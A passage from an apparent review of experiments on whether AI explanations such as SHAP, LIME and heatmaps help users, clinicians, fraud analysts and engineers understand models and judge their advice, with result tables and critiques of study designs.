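|---|---|---|
| After seeing the AI's outputs alone | not asked | 4.33 |
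| After exploring the SHAP scores | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the AI works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After predicting the AI's outputs | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing how well they had predicted | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The explanations at first made the online participants feel they understood more. By the end, however, 72 per cent of them rated their understanding lower than they had just after exploring the scores, and their average rating was lower than before they saw any explanation. In the moderated group, 63 per cent gave a lower rating at the end.

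The drop at the last step isn't surprising, because participants had just learned that they had done badly. Of eight questions, they answered an average of 2.85 correctly with a moderator and 2.66 online, compared with about 1.9 expected from guessing. The drop after the writing task is better evidence of the illusion, since participants had received no new information about the AI or their own performance. It appeared clearly only in the moderated group, who spent about 11 minutes writing, compared with about seven online. Perhaps people notice gaps in their understanding only after making a real effort to explain the system.

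Making predictions, on the other hand, didn't lower average ratings until participants learned their results. Someone who uses such a chart at work may therefore keep feeling well informed if nobody tells her when her expectations are wrong. The experiment doesn't show how much the SHAP scores helped with prediction, because everyone had seen them before taking the test.

### Inferring what the chart leaves out

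Readers can understand everything on a chart and still draw conclusions it doesn't support. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2024) tested for this with 200 people in the United Kingdom. About 70 per cent had no background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and 79 per cent reported little or no knowledge of machine learning, so this group is closer to lay users than most study samples.

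The participants saw four explanations of models that predict the risk of a disease: a bar chart of each feature's overall importance, a counterfactual statement, a map of how the prediction changes as two features vary, and the model itself, as a formula or a decision tree. The models were simple enough for the researchers to be certain that every explanation was accurate, so inaccuracy can't have caused any misreadings. The bar chart and the counterfactual take the same form as post-hoc explanations of opaque models, although the models here were not opaque.

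For each explanation, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer from the explanation". The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of them. The importance chart, for example, showed which measurements the model relied on most, but not whether higher values raised or lowered the risk. "Cannot infer" was therefore the correct response to a statement that raising someone's body mass index and insulin would raise the predicted risk.

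When an explanation gave enough information to judge a statement, 85 per cent of answers were right with the two-feature map and 68 per cent with the importance chart, but only 53 per cent with the counterfactual and 50 per cent with the model itself. The low figure for counterfactuals is a concern because they come closest to telling a refused applicant what to change. When the explanation didn't give enough information, participants did best with the counterfactual, but only 39 per cent recognised that they couldn't tell. Random choice among the three answers would give 33 per cent. More participants drew unsupported conclusions from the importance chart and the map, which they found easier to understand. With the importance chart, those who did so were also more confident than those who correctly said they couldn't tell.

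The test may exaggerate the problem somewhat. People answering a questionnaire usually expect each question to have an answer, and some may have avoided "cannot infer" because it felt like giving up. But customers probably bring the same expectation to a chart from their bank. If Ana's letter ranked income first, with no plus or minus sign, she would naturally assume that a higher income helps. She would be right at her own bank, but the ranking would look the same at a bank where a higher income counted against her.

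### How people reason with feature scores

In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) studied how people reason when they use feature scores to predict an AI's output. They first asked 20 undergraduates from various subjects to think aloud while predicting how an AI would label wines and other items, each described by five features. Some saw signed scores, with blue bars for features that pushed towards one label and red bars for features that pushed towards the other. Others saw unsigned scores, which showed how strongly features supported the AI's output and left out any that counted against it. Everyone also made predictions without scores.

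Without scores, the students picked one or two features that seemed to matter and ignored the rest. With signed scores, they all more or less weighed the blue bars against the red ones. They usually looked at the longest bars and considered the others only when the result seemed close. One student just counted the blue bars.

Unsigned scores led to a wider range of strategies:

- Some students looked at the features with the longest bars and tried to remember earlier cases with similar values. One chose a label because alcohol and sulphates had the longest bars and the values resembled those of an earlier wine.
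- Others worked out from experience which way each feature pushed, supplied the missing plus and minus signs themselves, and added up the bars.
- A few looked for patterns in the bars alone, such as "if acidity has a longer bar than alcohol, it's type 1". This is a mistake, because it ignores how acidic or alcoholic the wine is.
- At least one gave up on the scores after they seemed to lead to wrong answers, and went back to a few favourite features.

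The researchers then tested 335 people online. They had turned away another 165 who failed a short check that they could read the chart, so the results apply to people who understood at least its basics. Participants practised on ten cases and saw the AI's answer after each one. They then predicted its answers for 18 cases with scores and 18 without, and repeated the whole procedure in a second session. A comparison group never saw any scores.

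| Correct predictions | Income | Forest type | Wine quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed scores, visible during the test | 85.8% | 94.7% | 83.8% |
| Unsigned scores, visible during the test | 80.1% | 61.7% | 65.4% |
| Signed scores in practice, hidden during the test | 79.7% | 56.6% | 66.7% |
| Unsigned scores in practice, hidden during the test | 73.7% | 58.6% | 69.1% |
| No scores at any time | 68.4% | 58.0% | 61.3% |

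The high accuracy in the top row came from explanations that break the rule against giving away the answer. Signed scores add up to the AI's output, so participants only had to judge whether the blue or the red bars were longer in total. Without the scores, their accuracy on forest types fell from 95 to 57 per cent, about the same as for people who had never seen any scores, so they had learned almost nothing about the AI from the chart.

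Bin Rawshan and colleagues' tables only weakly support their description of lasting learning from the scores as a general trend. Of the six comparisons between people whose scores had been hidden and people who never had any, only one was statistically clear, for unsigned scores on wine. The 11-point advantage on income after practice with signed scores was not statistically clear, although it is about the same size as the gain that Hase and Bansal found, also with LIME on the same census data. Most people already have some idea of how age, education and marriage relate to income, which may help them remember what the scores showed, whereas few have any idea of how slope and shade relate to the kind of trees in a forest.

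The researchers wrote a small computer model of each strategy that the online participants might have used and checked which best matched each person's answers. When participants saw unsigned scores, 37 to 39 per cent of sessions fitted the strategy of supplying the signs themselves and adding up the scores, which also led to the most correct predictions. Another 22 to 35 per cent fitted the strategy of people who had no scores at all, which suggests that many participants were ignoring the explanation. When signed scores disappeared, 32 to 65 per cent of sessions still fitted adding up from memory, and the rest fitted relying on a few favourite features. About 14 per cent of participants seemed to be answering at random. These figures are inferences, and anyone using a strategy that the researchers hadn't modelled would have been counted under the nearest match.

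Bin Rawshan and colleagues suspect that heatmap methods that discard negative evidence, such as Grad-CAM, are harder to interpret for the same reason that unsigned scores are.

Adding up the bars should be easiest when they clearly favour one side. *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues, 2023) found some support for this among 46 people with experience in data science or machine learning. Participants studied LIME or SHAP explanations for three apartments that a model had labelled "low-price", then answered questions about how the features of two more would affect the model. The model's confidence was high for one of these and lower for the other. SHAP users averaged 8.2 points on the high-confidence apartment and 5.5 on the other, even though they saw the other second, when they had had more practice. LIME users did about equally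 well on both. Since there was only one apartment of each kind, the gap could be due to some other difference between the two.

People again misjudged how well they were doing. Fifteen of the 20 participants the researchers asked said the clear case was harder than the close one, but none of the 15 had answered the questions about the close case correctly. Some SHAP users also misread the bars because the software rescaled each chart to fit, so the longest bar filled the space even when every feature had a tiny effect.

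### When readers do gain

Readers seem to do better when they have few features to keep track of. In experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues with 1,250 lay users, summarised by Alqaraawi and colleagues, participants estimated a model's output better when it had two features instead of eight and its weights were visible. That model was a simple weighted sum, so they could work out the output by multiplying and adding. The clearest gains from post-hoc scores also came from short lists. The lists had five features both when LIME succeeded on income records and in the experiments by Bin Rawshan and colleagues. In the study by Chromik and colleagues, each borrower had seven features and participants did little better than guessing, but they also had to choose among five risk bands in most questions, which is harder than choosing between two labels.

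Plus and minus signs on the scores also help people predict the AI, at least while they can see the chart. In the forest-type task, people with signed scores were right 33 percentage points more often than people with unsigned ones. If a lender sends an applicant a list of "main factors" without saying which way each one counted, the applicant has to guess whether each one helped or hurt. The students with unsigned scores had to guess too, but they had ten practice cases to learn from.

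Practice with feedback probably matters too, although none of these experiments varied it separately. The online participants who predicted incomes, forest types and wines saw the AI's answer after every practice case, as did those in Baer and colleagues' experiment with peaks and valleys. But the people who never saw scores had the same feedback, and they reached only 58 to 68 per cent. Feedback may be what allows readers to connect a chart with the AI's behaviour, and they can also use it to notice when they have misunderstood the chart. A refused applicant normally sees one explanation of one decision and never finds out whether he understood it correctly.

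It may also help to show people the AI's mistakes. Of these experiments, only the one by Jalali and colleagues reported that readers became better at predicting an AI's mistakes. Participants had to predict the model's output for two apartments that it put in the wrong price class. After studying explanations of one correctly labelled apartment from each of the three classes, LIME users predicted correctly 20 times out of 48 and SHAP users 15 times out of 44, not much better than guessing. The researchers then added explanations of apartments close to the border between two classes, including some that the model had got wrong. Correct predictions rose to 31 out of 48 with LIME and 23 out of 44 with SHAP. However, participants were answering the same questions for the second time, and no group repeated them without the extra explanations, so familiarity could account for part of the rise.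 The participants were also experienced with data, and several SHAP users still found the additional charts confusing.

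## Experiments on decisions made with AI advice

The loan officer at Ben's bank can see the model's recommendation, so she has to decide whether to follow it rather than predict it. An explanation could help her notice a bad recommendation, but it could also make a bad one look well founded. Researchers have tested both possibilities with crowdworkers, clinicians and fraud analysts, among others. Most often, explanations either make little difference or make people more likely to accept advice without making them better at judging which advice to accept.

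### How persuasion can raise a score

An explanation can improve a user's decisions without teaching her anything, provided the AI is more accurate than she is. In an invented example, a loan officer judges 70 of 100 applications correctly on her own, and when she disagrees with the model, she follows its recommendation 40 per cent of the time. After the bank adds charts explaining the recommendations, she finds the model more convincing and follows it in 80 per cent of disagreements. She is no better at telling its good recommendations from its bad ones, so whether her accuracy rises or falls depends on whether the model is more accurate than her own judgment.

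| Model's own score | Disagreements where the model is right | Disagreements where she is right | Her score without charts | Her score with charts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 25 | 10 | 76 | 82 |
| 70 | 20 | 20 | 70 | 70 |
| 55 | 15 | 30 | 64 | 58 |

In the first row, she and the model are both right about 60 applications and disagree about 35. With the charts, she accepts the model's answer in 20 of the 25 disagreements where it is right, up from 10. She keeps her own answer in only two of the ten where she is right, down from six. Her score is therefore 60 + 20 + 2 = 82. She also follows 13 of the model's 15 wrong recommendations, up from nine. This over-reliance rises from 60 to 87 per cent in all three rows, whether her score rises, falls or stays the same.

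In an experiment by Lai and Tan (2019), participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, a task the AI did much better than people do. Some participants saw only the AI's answer. Others also saw a heatmap of the words behind the answer, two similar reviews, or a heatmap that highlighted words at random. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that accuracy was 10 percentage points higher with the real heatmap than with the answer alone, 8 points higher with the similar reviews and 7 points higher with the random heatmap. Random highlighting contains no information about a review, so most of the gain probably came from making the AI's answer more persuasive. The real heatmap's extra three points could be due to chance, since its confidence interval (7 to 13 points) overlaps with the random heatmap's (3 to 10).

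*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier reanalysis of the same experiment, found that always accepting the AI's answer would have beaten almost every group. Participants who simply learned how accurate the AI was did better than those who saw a heatmap.

A dummy explanation is therefore a useful control. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020) used one in an experiment with 796 crowdworkers, who chose between two models rather than taking advice from one. Both models predicted the prices of Airbnb listings in New York. One was trained on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings, which made the second less accurate. In each of ten rounds, participants saw a bar chart of feature scores for each model and picked the model they expected to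 be more accurate.

| Scores on the chart | Correct choices, 19 features in the data | Correct choices, eight further features added | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 49.5% | 60.2% | 54.8% |
| Weights of a ridge regression | 55.1% | 46.7% | 50.9% |
| Weights of a lasso regression | 54.1% | 54.3% | 54.2% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% | 61.6% |

Ridge and lasso regressions are simple weighted sums, so their charts showed the weights that the models actually used. SHAP was the only post-hoc method. People who saw SHAP charts scored 69.5 per cent, almost 20 points better than a coin toss, but people who saw random numbers for the same data scored 60.2 per cent. Dinu and colleagues suspect that the people shown random numbers looked at each model's error on the displayed listing, which was lower for the better model in six rounds out of ten. Compared with random numbers, SHAP added about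 nine points with the extra features and three without them. People who saw the ridge weights scored 13 points lower than those who saw random numbers in the larger dataset, although these weights might seem the easiest to understand. The number of features on the chart made no clear difference.

### When people and the AI are about equally good

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, gave people an AI that was about as accurate as they were, as in the middle row of the invented table. Participants either judged whether product reviews were positive or answered multiple-choice questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. One group saw the AI's answer without an explanation. Other groups also saw an explanation for its most likely answer, explanations for its two most likely answers, or a display that switched between these two formats.

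According to the 2024 reanalysis by Guo and colleagues, people with the AI did better on the LSAT questions than either people or the AI alone, which researchers call complementary performance. This happened even without explanations, and adding them brought no clear improvement. Explanations raised people's scores on questions that the AI got right and lowered them on questions that it got wrong. For the product reviews, Guo and colleagues estimated that the effect of every type of explanation was between a loss of two percentage points and a gain of one. Even the explanations written by human experts made no difference, so the poor results are unlikely to be due only to software that misrepresents how the AI reached its answers.

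Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had failed to help because people over-relied on the AI. Over-reliance could mean accepting the AI's answers too often or accepting the wrong ones. The officer in the middle row of the table disagrees with the model on 40 applications, and she is right on 20 of them and the model on the other 20. If she accepts 20 of the model's answers at random, she scores 70, but if she accepts exactly the 20 that are right, she scores 90. She accepts the same number of the model's answers in both cases, so telling her to trust it more or less wouldn't raise her score from 70 to 90, because she still wouldn't know which of its answers were right.

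Guo and colleagues measured both mistakes in their 2024 reanalysis of the LSAT data. Participants accepted the AI's answers somewhat too often, but this lowered their scores very little. Nearly all of the gap between their scores and the best achievable score came from accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones, and explanations didn't clearly reduce it. The researchers estimated the best achievable score by assuming an ideal decision-maker who knows how likely the AI and the person are to be right on each question. Their method can set that score too high, but a more cautious calculation supported the same conclusions.

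Larger reviews have reached similar results. Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*, found that people performed better with an explained AI than on their own, but found no effect from adding explanations to the same AI help. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments on AI help of every kind. On average, people working with an AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Roughly half of the results came from AI help with explanations, which, as Guo and colleagues note, did not significantly improve decisions.

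An average effect near zero could still include some tasks where explanations help and others where they do harm. It could also mean that many people never read the explanations.

### How closely people read

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, set out to study trust but found that many participants had barely looked at the explanations. The 283 people in the analysis each predicted whether 15 university students would graduate or drop out. They made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion, and made a final choice. The AI was right about 11 of the 15 students. One group saw no explanation, while the others saw feature scores as coloured cells in the table of student data, as a bar chart or as a paragraph of text.

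The researchers hid an instruction in one explanation telling participants to choose the wrong answer. Eighty-seven per cent of the people tested this way missed it. All of them later passed an ordinary attention check in the final questionnaire, so they probably weren't clicking at random. Across the experiment, participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion and explanation in 44.8 per cent of cases.

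The hidden instruction always appeared on an easy case where the AI agreed with the participant's first choice, so participants had little reason to read on. People took 46 per cent less time over their final choice when the AI agreed with them than when it didn't. This saves effort, but it makes people least likely to catch an error when they have made the same one themselves. People also spent almost twice as long when the AI coloured the table as when it gave only a suggestion, about three times as long with a bar chart and four times as long with text.

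Final choices made in under two seconds were right 75.1 per cent of the time, compared with 66.8 per cent for those that took more than 20 seconds, probably because people spent longer on difficult cases. Accuracy rose from 65.5 per cent before the AI's suggestion to 72.3 per cent afterwards. The second figure is about the same as the AI's own accuracy, 73 per cent, and it includes the group that saw no explanations, so the rise isn't evidence that the explanations helped.

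### Making the answer cheaper to check

Skipping an explanation may be sensible if reading it takes as much work as doing the task. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking the AI against the benefit of being right. On this view, an explanation reduces over-reliance only if it makes checking much easier. For example, a loan officer who has to compare every bar on a chart with the applicant's file saves no time over just reading the file.

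The experiments used mazes, because a maze can be made harder without changing the kind of explanation. Participants had to find which of four exits a maze led to, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80 per cent of the time. Half of the 340 people in the first experiment saw only the suggested exit, while the other half also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the route passed through a wall, so anyone who followed the line could see the error.

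On mazes of 10 by 10 squares, which people could easily solve themselves, the drawn route made no difference to over-reliance. On mazes of 50 by 50 squares, which are slow to solve unaided, people who saw the route followed wrong suggestions less often and were more accurate. Vasconcelos and colleagues had also predicted an improvement on mazes of 25 by 25, but found none. In their later experiments, over-reliance fell further when the explanation was easier to follow, and it also fell when correct answers earned more money. The five experiments involved 731 people.

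The maze experiments show that explanations can reduce over-reliance even without measures that force people to think harder, such as a delay before the explanation appears. But the researchers designed the explanations so that people could see the AI's error as a line through a wall. A feature attribution for a bad loan decision contains no such visible sign of a mistake. It may show that debt contributed most to a refusal, which is a good reason to refuse someone, but the refusal may still be wrong.

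Fok and Weld (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2023) argue that an explanation helps people beat both their own unaided score and the AI's only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer. A route drawn through a maze lets them do this. If the question is where Albert Einstein was born, so does a highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia saying he was born in Ulm. Highlighted words in a film review are not enough to verify whether the reviewer liked the film, because a reader who sees praise for the special effects still has to read the rest.

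Even a poor AI can be useful if people can verify its answers. In one of Fok and Weld's examples, an AI names the right object in 10 per cent of photographs, and a person working alone is right in 50 per cent. If she can always tell when the AI is right, she can accept those answers and judge the other 90 per cent herself, which gives her 10 + 45 = 55 per cent right. If she cannot check the answers of an AI that is right 85 per cent of the time, she can match its accuracy by copying it, but she has no reliable way to exceed it.

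For many important decisions, no explanation could offer that kind of check. Whether a loan applicant will repay, for example, depends on future events such as illness or redundancy. An explanation may still expose a gross fault, such as an AI basing its diagnosis of a lung scan on a mark outside the lung. Fok and Weld think that this seldom helps, because wrong answers can come with sensible explanations and right answers with strange ones. Even when a strange explanation makes a user suspicious, she still has to solve the problem from scratch.

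Fok and Weld support their account with a table of 29 decision tasks from published experiments. In the five tasks where they judged that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, people with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. Explanations never clearly produced this result in the other 24. In three of those, people with the AI did outperform both, but they also did so when shown only the AI's answer and its stated confidence. Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were available, so their judgments may have favoured their theory. Of the five successful tasks, one was a maze experiment and four used written reasons, which people could explore interactively in two of the tasks. None of the five used feature scores or heatmaps.

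Fok and Weld's account also raises a problem with the usual measure of over-reliance. Suppose two people with identical files apply for loans, the model recommends approving both, and the loan officer agrees. One repays and the other defaults. By the usual definition, the officer relied on the model appropriately in the first case and over-relied in the second, although she could not have told them apart. Fok and Weld would instead ask whether the model was more likely to be right than she was, given what she knew at the time. The usual measure causes less trouble for questions with a fixed answer, such as the mazes, than for forecasts, where some of what it counts as over-reliance is bad luck.

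### How much new information an explanation contains

Guo and colleagues object that an explanation can be useful without verifying anything. A chart might show a loan officer that the model gave great weight to a salary she knows is out of date. She still wouldn't know whether the applicant will repay, but she would have a good reason to rely on her own knowledge.

Their method estimates how much such help could improve decisions. First, it calculates how well an ideal decision-maker could do knowing only the decisions that people make without explanations. Next, it adds the explanation and measures how much the ideal score rises. Finally, it gives the ideal decision-maker all the facts of the case, which sets the upper limit. If the second step adds almost nothing, the explanation itself contains little information that people's own judgments don't already reflect. Any benefit would have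 to come from helping people use the other facts of the case better.

For the fake hotel reviews, the real heatmaps and the similar reviews accounted for roughly 26 to 39 per cent of the possible improvement. For the product reviews, explanations accounted for almost none of it in one dataset and little in the other. Guo and colleagues say that the method would have predicted the disappointing results for product reviews if used before the experiment. As an easy first step, researchers can therefore test people without explanations to find out what they are missing.

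The calculation doesn't fully explain the hotel review results. The random heatmaps contained no useful information for an ideal decision-maker, yet they raised people's accuracy by seven points. Because the calculation measures only useful information, it can't account for a gain that came from persuasion. It is better at identifying explanations that are unlikely to help than at explaining why a particular group's score rose.

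### Clinicians who received biased advice

Professionals might do better than crowdworkers because they know the task well enough to notice when an AI gives a bad reason. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written case descriptions that included chest X-rays. The possible causes were pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The clinicians judged some cases alone and others with an AI's predictions. About half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps over the X-rays with those predictions.

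Some of the predictions came from a deliberately biased AI. One version, for example, was more likely to predict pneumonia if the patient was 80 or older. The heatmaps for the biased predictions highlighted parts of the image that had no bearing on the diagnosis, which should have been a warning.

| AI predictions | Change from the clinicians' unaided accuracy of 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Standard AI, no heatmap | +2.9 points |
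| Standard AI with heatmap | +4.4 points |
| Biased AI, no heatmap | −11.3 points |
| Biased AI with heatmap | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps didn't reliably protect clinicians from the biased AI. Accuracy was 2.3 points higher with them than without them, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 2.7 points lower to 7.2 points higher. Although the heatmaps could therefore have prevented a good part of the damage, clinicians who saw them were still much less accurate than clinicians who had no AI. A bank with a biased model couldn't assume that its loan officers would notice the bias just because each recommendation came with a chart.

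### Fraud review

Fraud analysts decide whether a card payment or an online order is genuine, often within a minute or two, and many already see a model's risk score. Researchers have tested explanations in this setting several times, using real transactions and working analysts.

In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Belém and colleagues (2021) gave fraud analysts information in three stages: first only the transaction data, then the data with the model's score, and finally the data, the score and an explanation from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter. The analysts were slowest but most accurate with the data alone. Seeing the score made them less accurate, and adding explanations restored only part of the lost accuracy.

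All three methods made the analysts more accurate than the score alone did. But the analysts were more accurate still, though slower, in the first stage, when they had neither a score nor an explanation. Without that stage, the experiment would have made the methods look useful.

In a second experiment on the same kind of work, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024) changed parts of the earlier design that didn't match how analysts work. Their paper, *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, reports no evidence that the explanations helped, not even the partial benefit seen earlier. Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) point out in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* that conclusions can change when researchers use measures that match the business's goals and include options that analysts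 really have, such as passing a case to a senior colleague. Plain accuracy counts every mistake equally, but approving a large fraudulent order usually costs a shop much more than sending a small genuine one for review.

In the most detailed study, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compared eight versions of Shapley values, which differ in what they substitute for an absent feature. Thirty-seven people completed 3,735 reviews. For each case they saw a risk score, the case data and, except in the comparison condition, a bar chart of the four largest feature scores with short written reasons. They then chose "risk" or "no risk", said how confident they were, and rated the explanation as clear or confusing.

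The results are odds ratios, where 1 means no difference. If someone would otherwise feel strongly confident in 50 of 100 decisions, an odds ratio of 1.5 means they would feel that way in 60. Each version's odds ratios for accuracy and confidence are relative to showing no explanation, and those for clarity are relative to the average explanation.

| What replaces an absent feature | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
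|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| The average value | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Any value in the feature's range | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
| Values from a random case | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Values from random cases, a separate one for each feature | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Values from cases that match on the other features | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Values that would change the output | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
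| Values from cases whose outputs fall in a chosen range | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

No version clearly changed accuracy, but the estimates are imprecise, and the two most extreme, 0.76 and 1.19, are compatible with a moderate loss or gain. Accuracy depended far more on how close the model's score was to the truth. Participants were right less often when the score was further off. This could be because they followed the model when it was wrong, or because those cases were difficult for everyone.

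Oliveira e Silva and colleagues write in their abstract that explanations "consistently increased decision confidence", but the results in their table are more mixed. They report that three versions raised confidence, with odds ratios of 1.49, 1.55 and 1.58. A fourth, at 1.30, is borderline, and the other four range from 1.02 to 1.20. They warn that higher confidence with unchanged accuracy risks automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine. That worry is reasonable, but they didn't report how often people followed wrong advice, so the experiment doesn't show that over-reliance rose.

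Two of the three versions that raised people's confidence were also the least accurately calculated. The researchers used a neural network to approximate the Shapley values quickly, as a company would need to, and compared its results with those of a slower reference method. The two methods agreed on the most important feature 80 to 90 per cent of the time for six versions, but only 63 per cent of the time for the version based on matching cases and 53 per cent for the version based on changing the output.

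Common automated tests of explanation quality didn't predict which explanations people would find clear or reassuring. Participants felt less confident when an explanation's scores were concentrated on a few features, although researchers often assume that shorter explanations are easier to use.

This study provides limited evidence about fraud analysts, because only five of the 37 participants were professional fraud analysts and the results combine five datasets, four of which concerned maternal health, income and two kinds of credit. Twenty-five participants had used Shapley explanations before, and 18 rated their knowledge of machine learning as high, so inexperience with the charts is unlikely to explain the lack of improvement.

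### Where professionals gained

Heatmaps improved inspection work in two randomised experiments reported in *Explainable AI Improves Task Performance in Human–AI Collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024). In the first, factory workers looked for defects in photographs of electronic products, and in the second, radiologists looked for signs of disease in chest X-rays. Everyone saw the AI's assessment, and half also saw a heatmap of the image areas that led to it. With heatmaps, the factory workers performed 7.7 percentage points better and the radiologists 4.7 points better. Both differences were statistically significant.

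These results fit the idea that explanations help when they make an AI's answer easier to check. An AI's score can alert an inspector to a possible defect on a circuit board, but she then has to search the whole board for it. A heatmap shows her where to look, and she can often see for herself whether a part there is damaged, without knowing how the AI detected the fault. A bar chart about a loan applicant doesn't direct the loan officer to anything that would settle whether the applicant will repay.

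Jabbour and colleagues also used heatmaps on chest X-rays, with less success. One difference is that their clinicians had to choose between causes of respiratory failure, which can look alike on an X-ray, instead of deciding whether an abnormality was present. Seeing which part of the lung influenced the AI doesn't settle whether the cause is pneumonia or heart failure. Their main test also used an AI they had deliberately biased, so its heatmaps pointed to the wrong places.

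Other medical studies suggest that the benefit of explanations depends on their type and on who reads them. In a 2024 experiment by Prinster and colleagues, described by Kraft and colleagues, radiologists were more accurate with explanations that marked features of the image they were reading than with explanations based on typical examples. In a 2023 study by Gaube and colleagues, less experienced clinicians benefited most, and experienced ones did not benefit significantly.

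Kraft and colleagues ran their own experiment with eight professional sleep scorers, who search overnight recordings of brain waves and other signals for arousals, the brief disturbances that interrupt sleep. Each scorer worked on about three hours of sleep from each of four patients. The AI's suggestions were available either from the start or only after the scorer had finished, as a second check. For two patients, the suggestions came without explanations. For the other two, the scorers could also see the AI's confidence over time, the threshold it used, the most likely start of each arousal, and feature attributions for the signals behind it.

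When the AI served as a second check, the scorers' median performance was about 30 per cent better with the additional information than without it. That is a large difference for experienced professionals, but it's hard to credit it to the feature attributions. Most of the improvement may have come from the confidence display, which showed directly which suggestions were doubtful. Each condition also used a different patient's recording. The AI found 95 per cent of the arousals in the recording used for the explained second check and 85 per cent in the one used for the unexplained check, although its overall accuracy was almost the same in both.

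The result also depends on which labels count as correct. Kraft and colleagues measured the 30 per cent gain against labels from the clinic that had supplied the AI's training data. A scorer who accepted more of the AI's suggestions would tend to move closer to those labels, whether or not she had understood anything. The researchers also compared the scorers with a consensus of several scorers' judgments. On that measure, they averaged 0.57 both with and without the AI's help, on a scale where 1 means finding every arousal with no false alarms. With help, the number of missed arousals fell from 23 to 12, but false alarms rose from 61 to 90. These averages combine explained and unexplained help, and the consensus is also biased, because it came largely from the same scorers' unaided work. The scorers agreed with one another only slightly more than chance, so neither set of labels is a firm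 standard.

The additional information slowed the work, as did using the AI as a second check. Even so, seven of the eight scorers said they would use the system with minor changes or none.

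## Studies of engineers who use explanations

Unlike a loan officer, an engineer who sees a strange explanation can change the input and rerun the model, or search the training data for the cause. Explanation methods became popular in large part because researchers worked this way and caught models relying on spurious cues. In later studies, working data scientists and people with a mix of technical backgrounds used similar tools but often missed faults that researchers had planted.

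### Faults that explanations exposed

The best-known example of an explanation exposing a flaw in a model comes from the paper that introduced LIME. An image classifier seemed able to recognise wolves, but LIME's explanations highlighted the snow behind them. Ribeiro and colleagues had deliberately trained the classifier to rely on the snow, so they knew what the explanations ought to show.

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found a fault that nobody had planted. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, which Alqaraawi and colleagues later tested on people, to make heatmaps for a neural network and an older type of image classifier. Both scored well on a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. For some photographs of horses, the network's heatmap marked the horse and rider, while the older classifier's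 marked the bottom left corner, where a small tag named the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag.

To test the suspicion, the researchers then cut the tag out of horse photographs. The older classifier's output for "horse" weakened a lot, while the network's hardly changed. When they pasted a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the older classifier's answer switched from "car" to "horse". They call this Clever Hans behaviour, after a horse that seemed to understand human language but was reading the faces of the people who questioned him (*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, 2024).

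The neural network also had a fault. It accepted only square pictures, so the software padded the borders of the others. In photographs of aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to treat this as a sign of an aeroplane. Although Lapuschkin and colleagues were experts in the method, they missed this unexpected cue when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by eye. They found it only with software that groups similar heatmaps, which showed that the network recognised aeroplanes in several very different ways.

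A bright tag on a heatmap is also weaker evidence than it looks. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs and put a translucent watermark on some of the photographs. For one set of networks, the watermark appeared in 80 per cent of the dog photographs and 20 per cent of the cat photographs, which made it a useful cue. For a second set it appeared in half the photographs of each animal, and for a third it never appeared. The first set did come to rely on it. Given a random dog and cat, these networks ranked the dog as more dog-like 92 per cent of the time, but only 79 per cent of the time when the watermark was no longer correlated with the animal.

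Clark and colleagues then made heatmaps with five methods, including two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation. When a test photograph had a watermark, the marked area received about twice the average importance, whichever set of networks had produced the heatmap. The watermark's importance was highest for the networks that had never seen one in training. Whether the watermark had been a real cue or a meaningless one in training accounted for only 2 to 3 per cent of the variation in its importance. An engineer who saw the watermark highlighted would therefore have learned very little about whether her network relied on it.

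The discovery about the horses still stands, because the cut-and-paste tests established it independently of the heatmap. Conspicuous objects also don't always dominate a heatmap, since the neural network's heatmaps of the horse photographs centred on the horse and rider. But the engineer could use the heatmap only as a hint about where to look, and still had to change the picture to check whether the hint was right.

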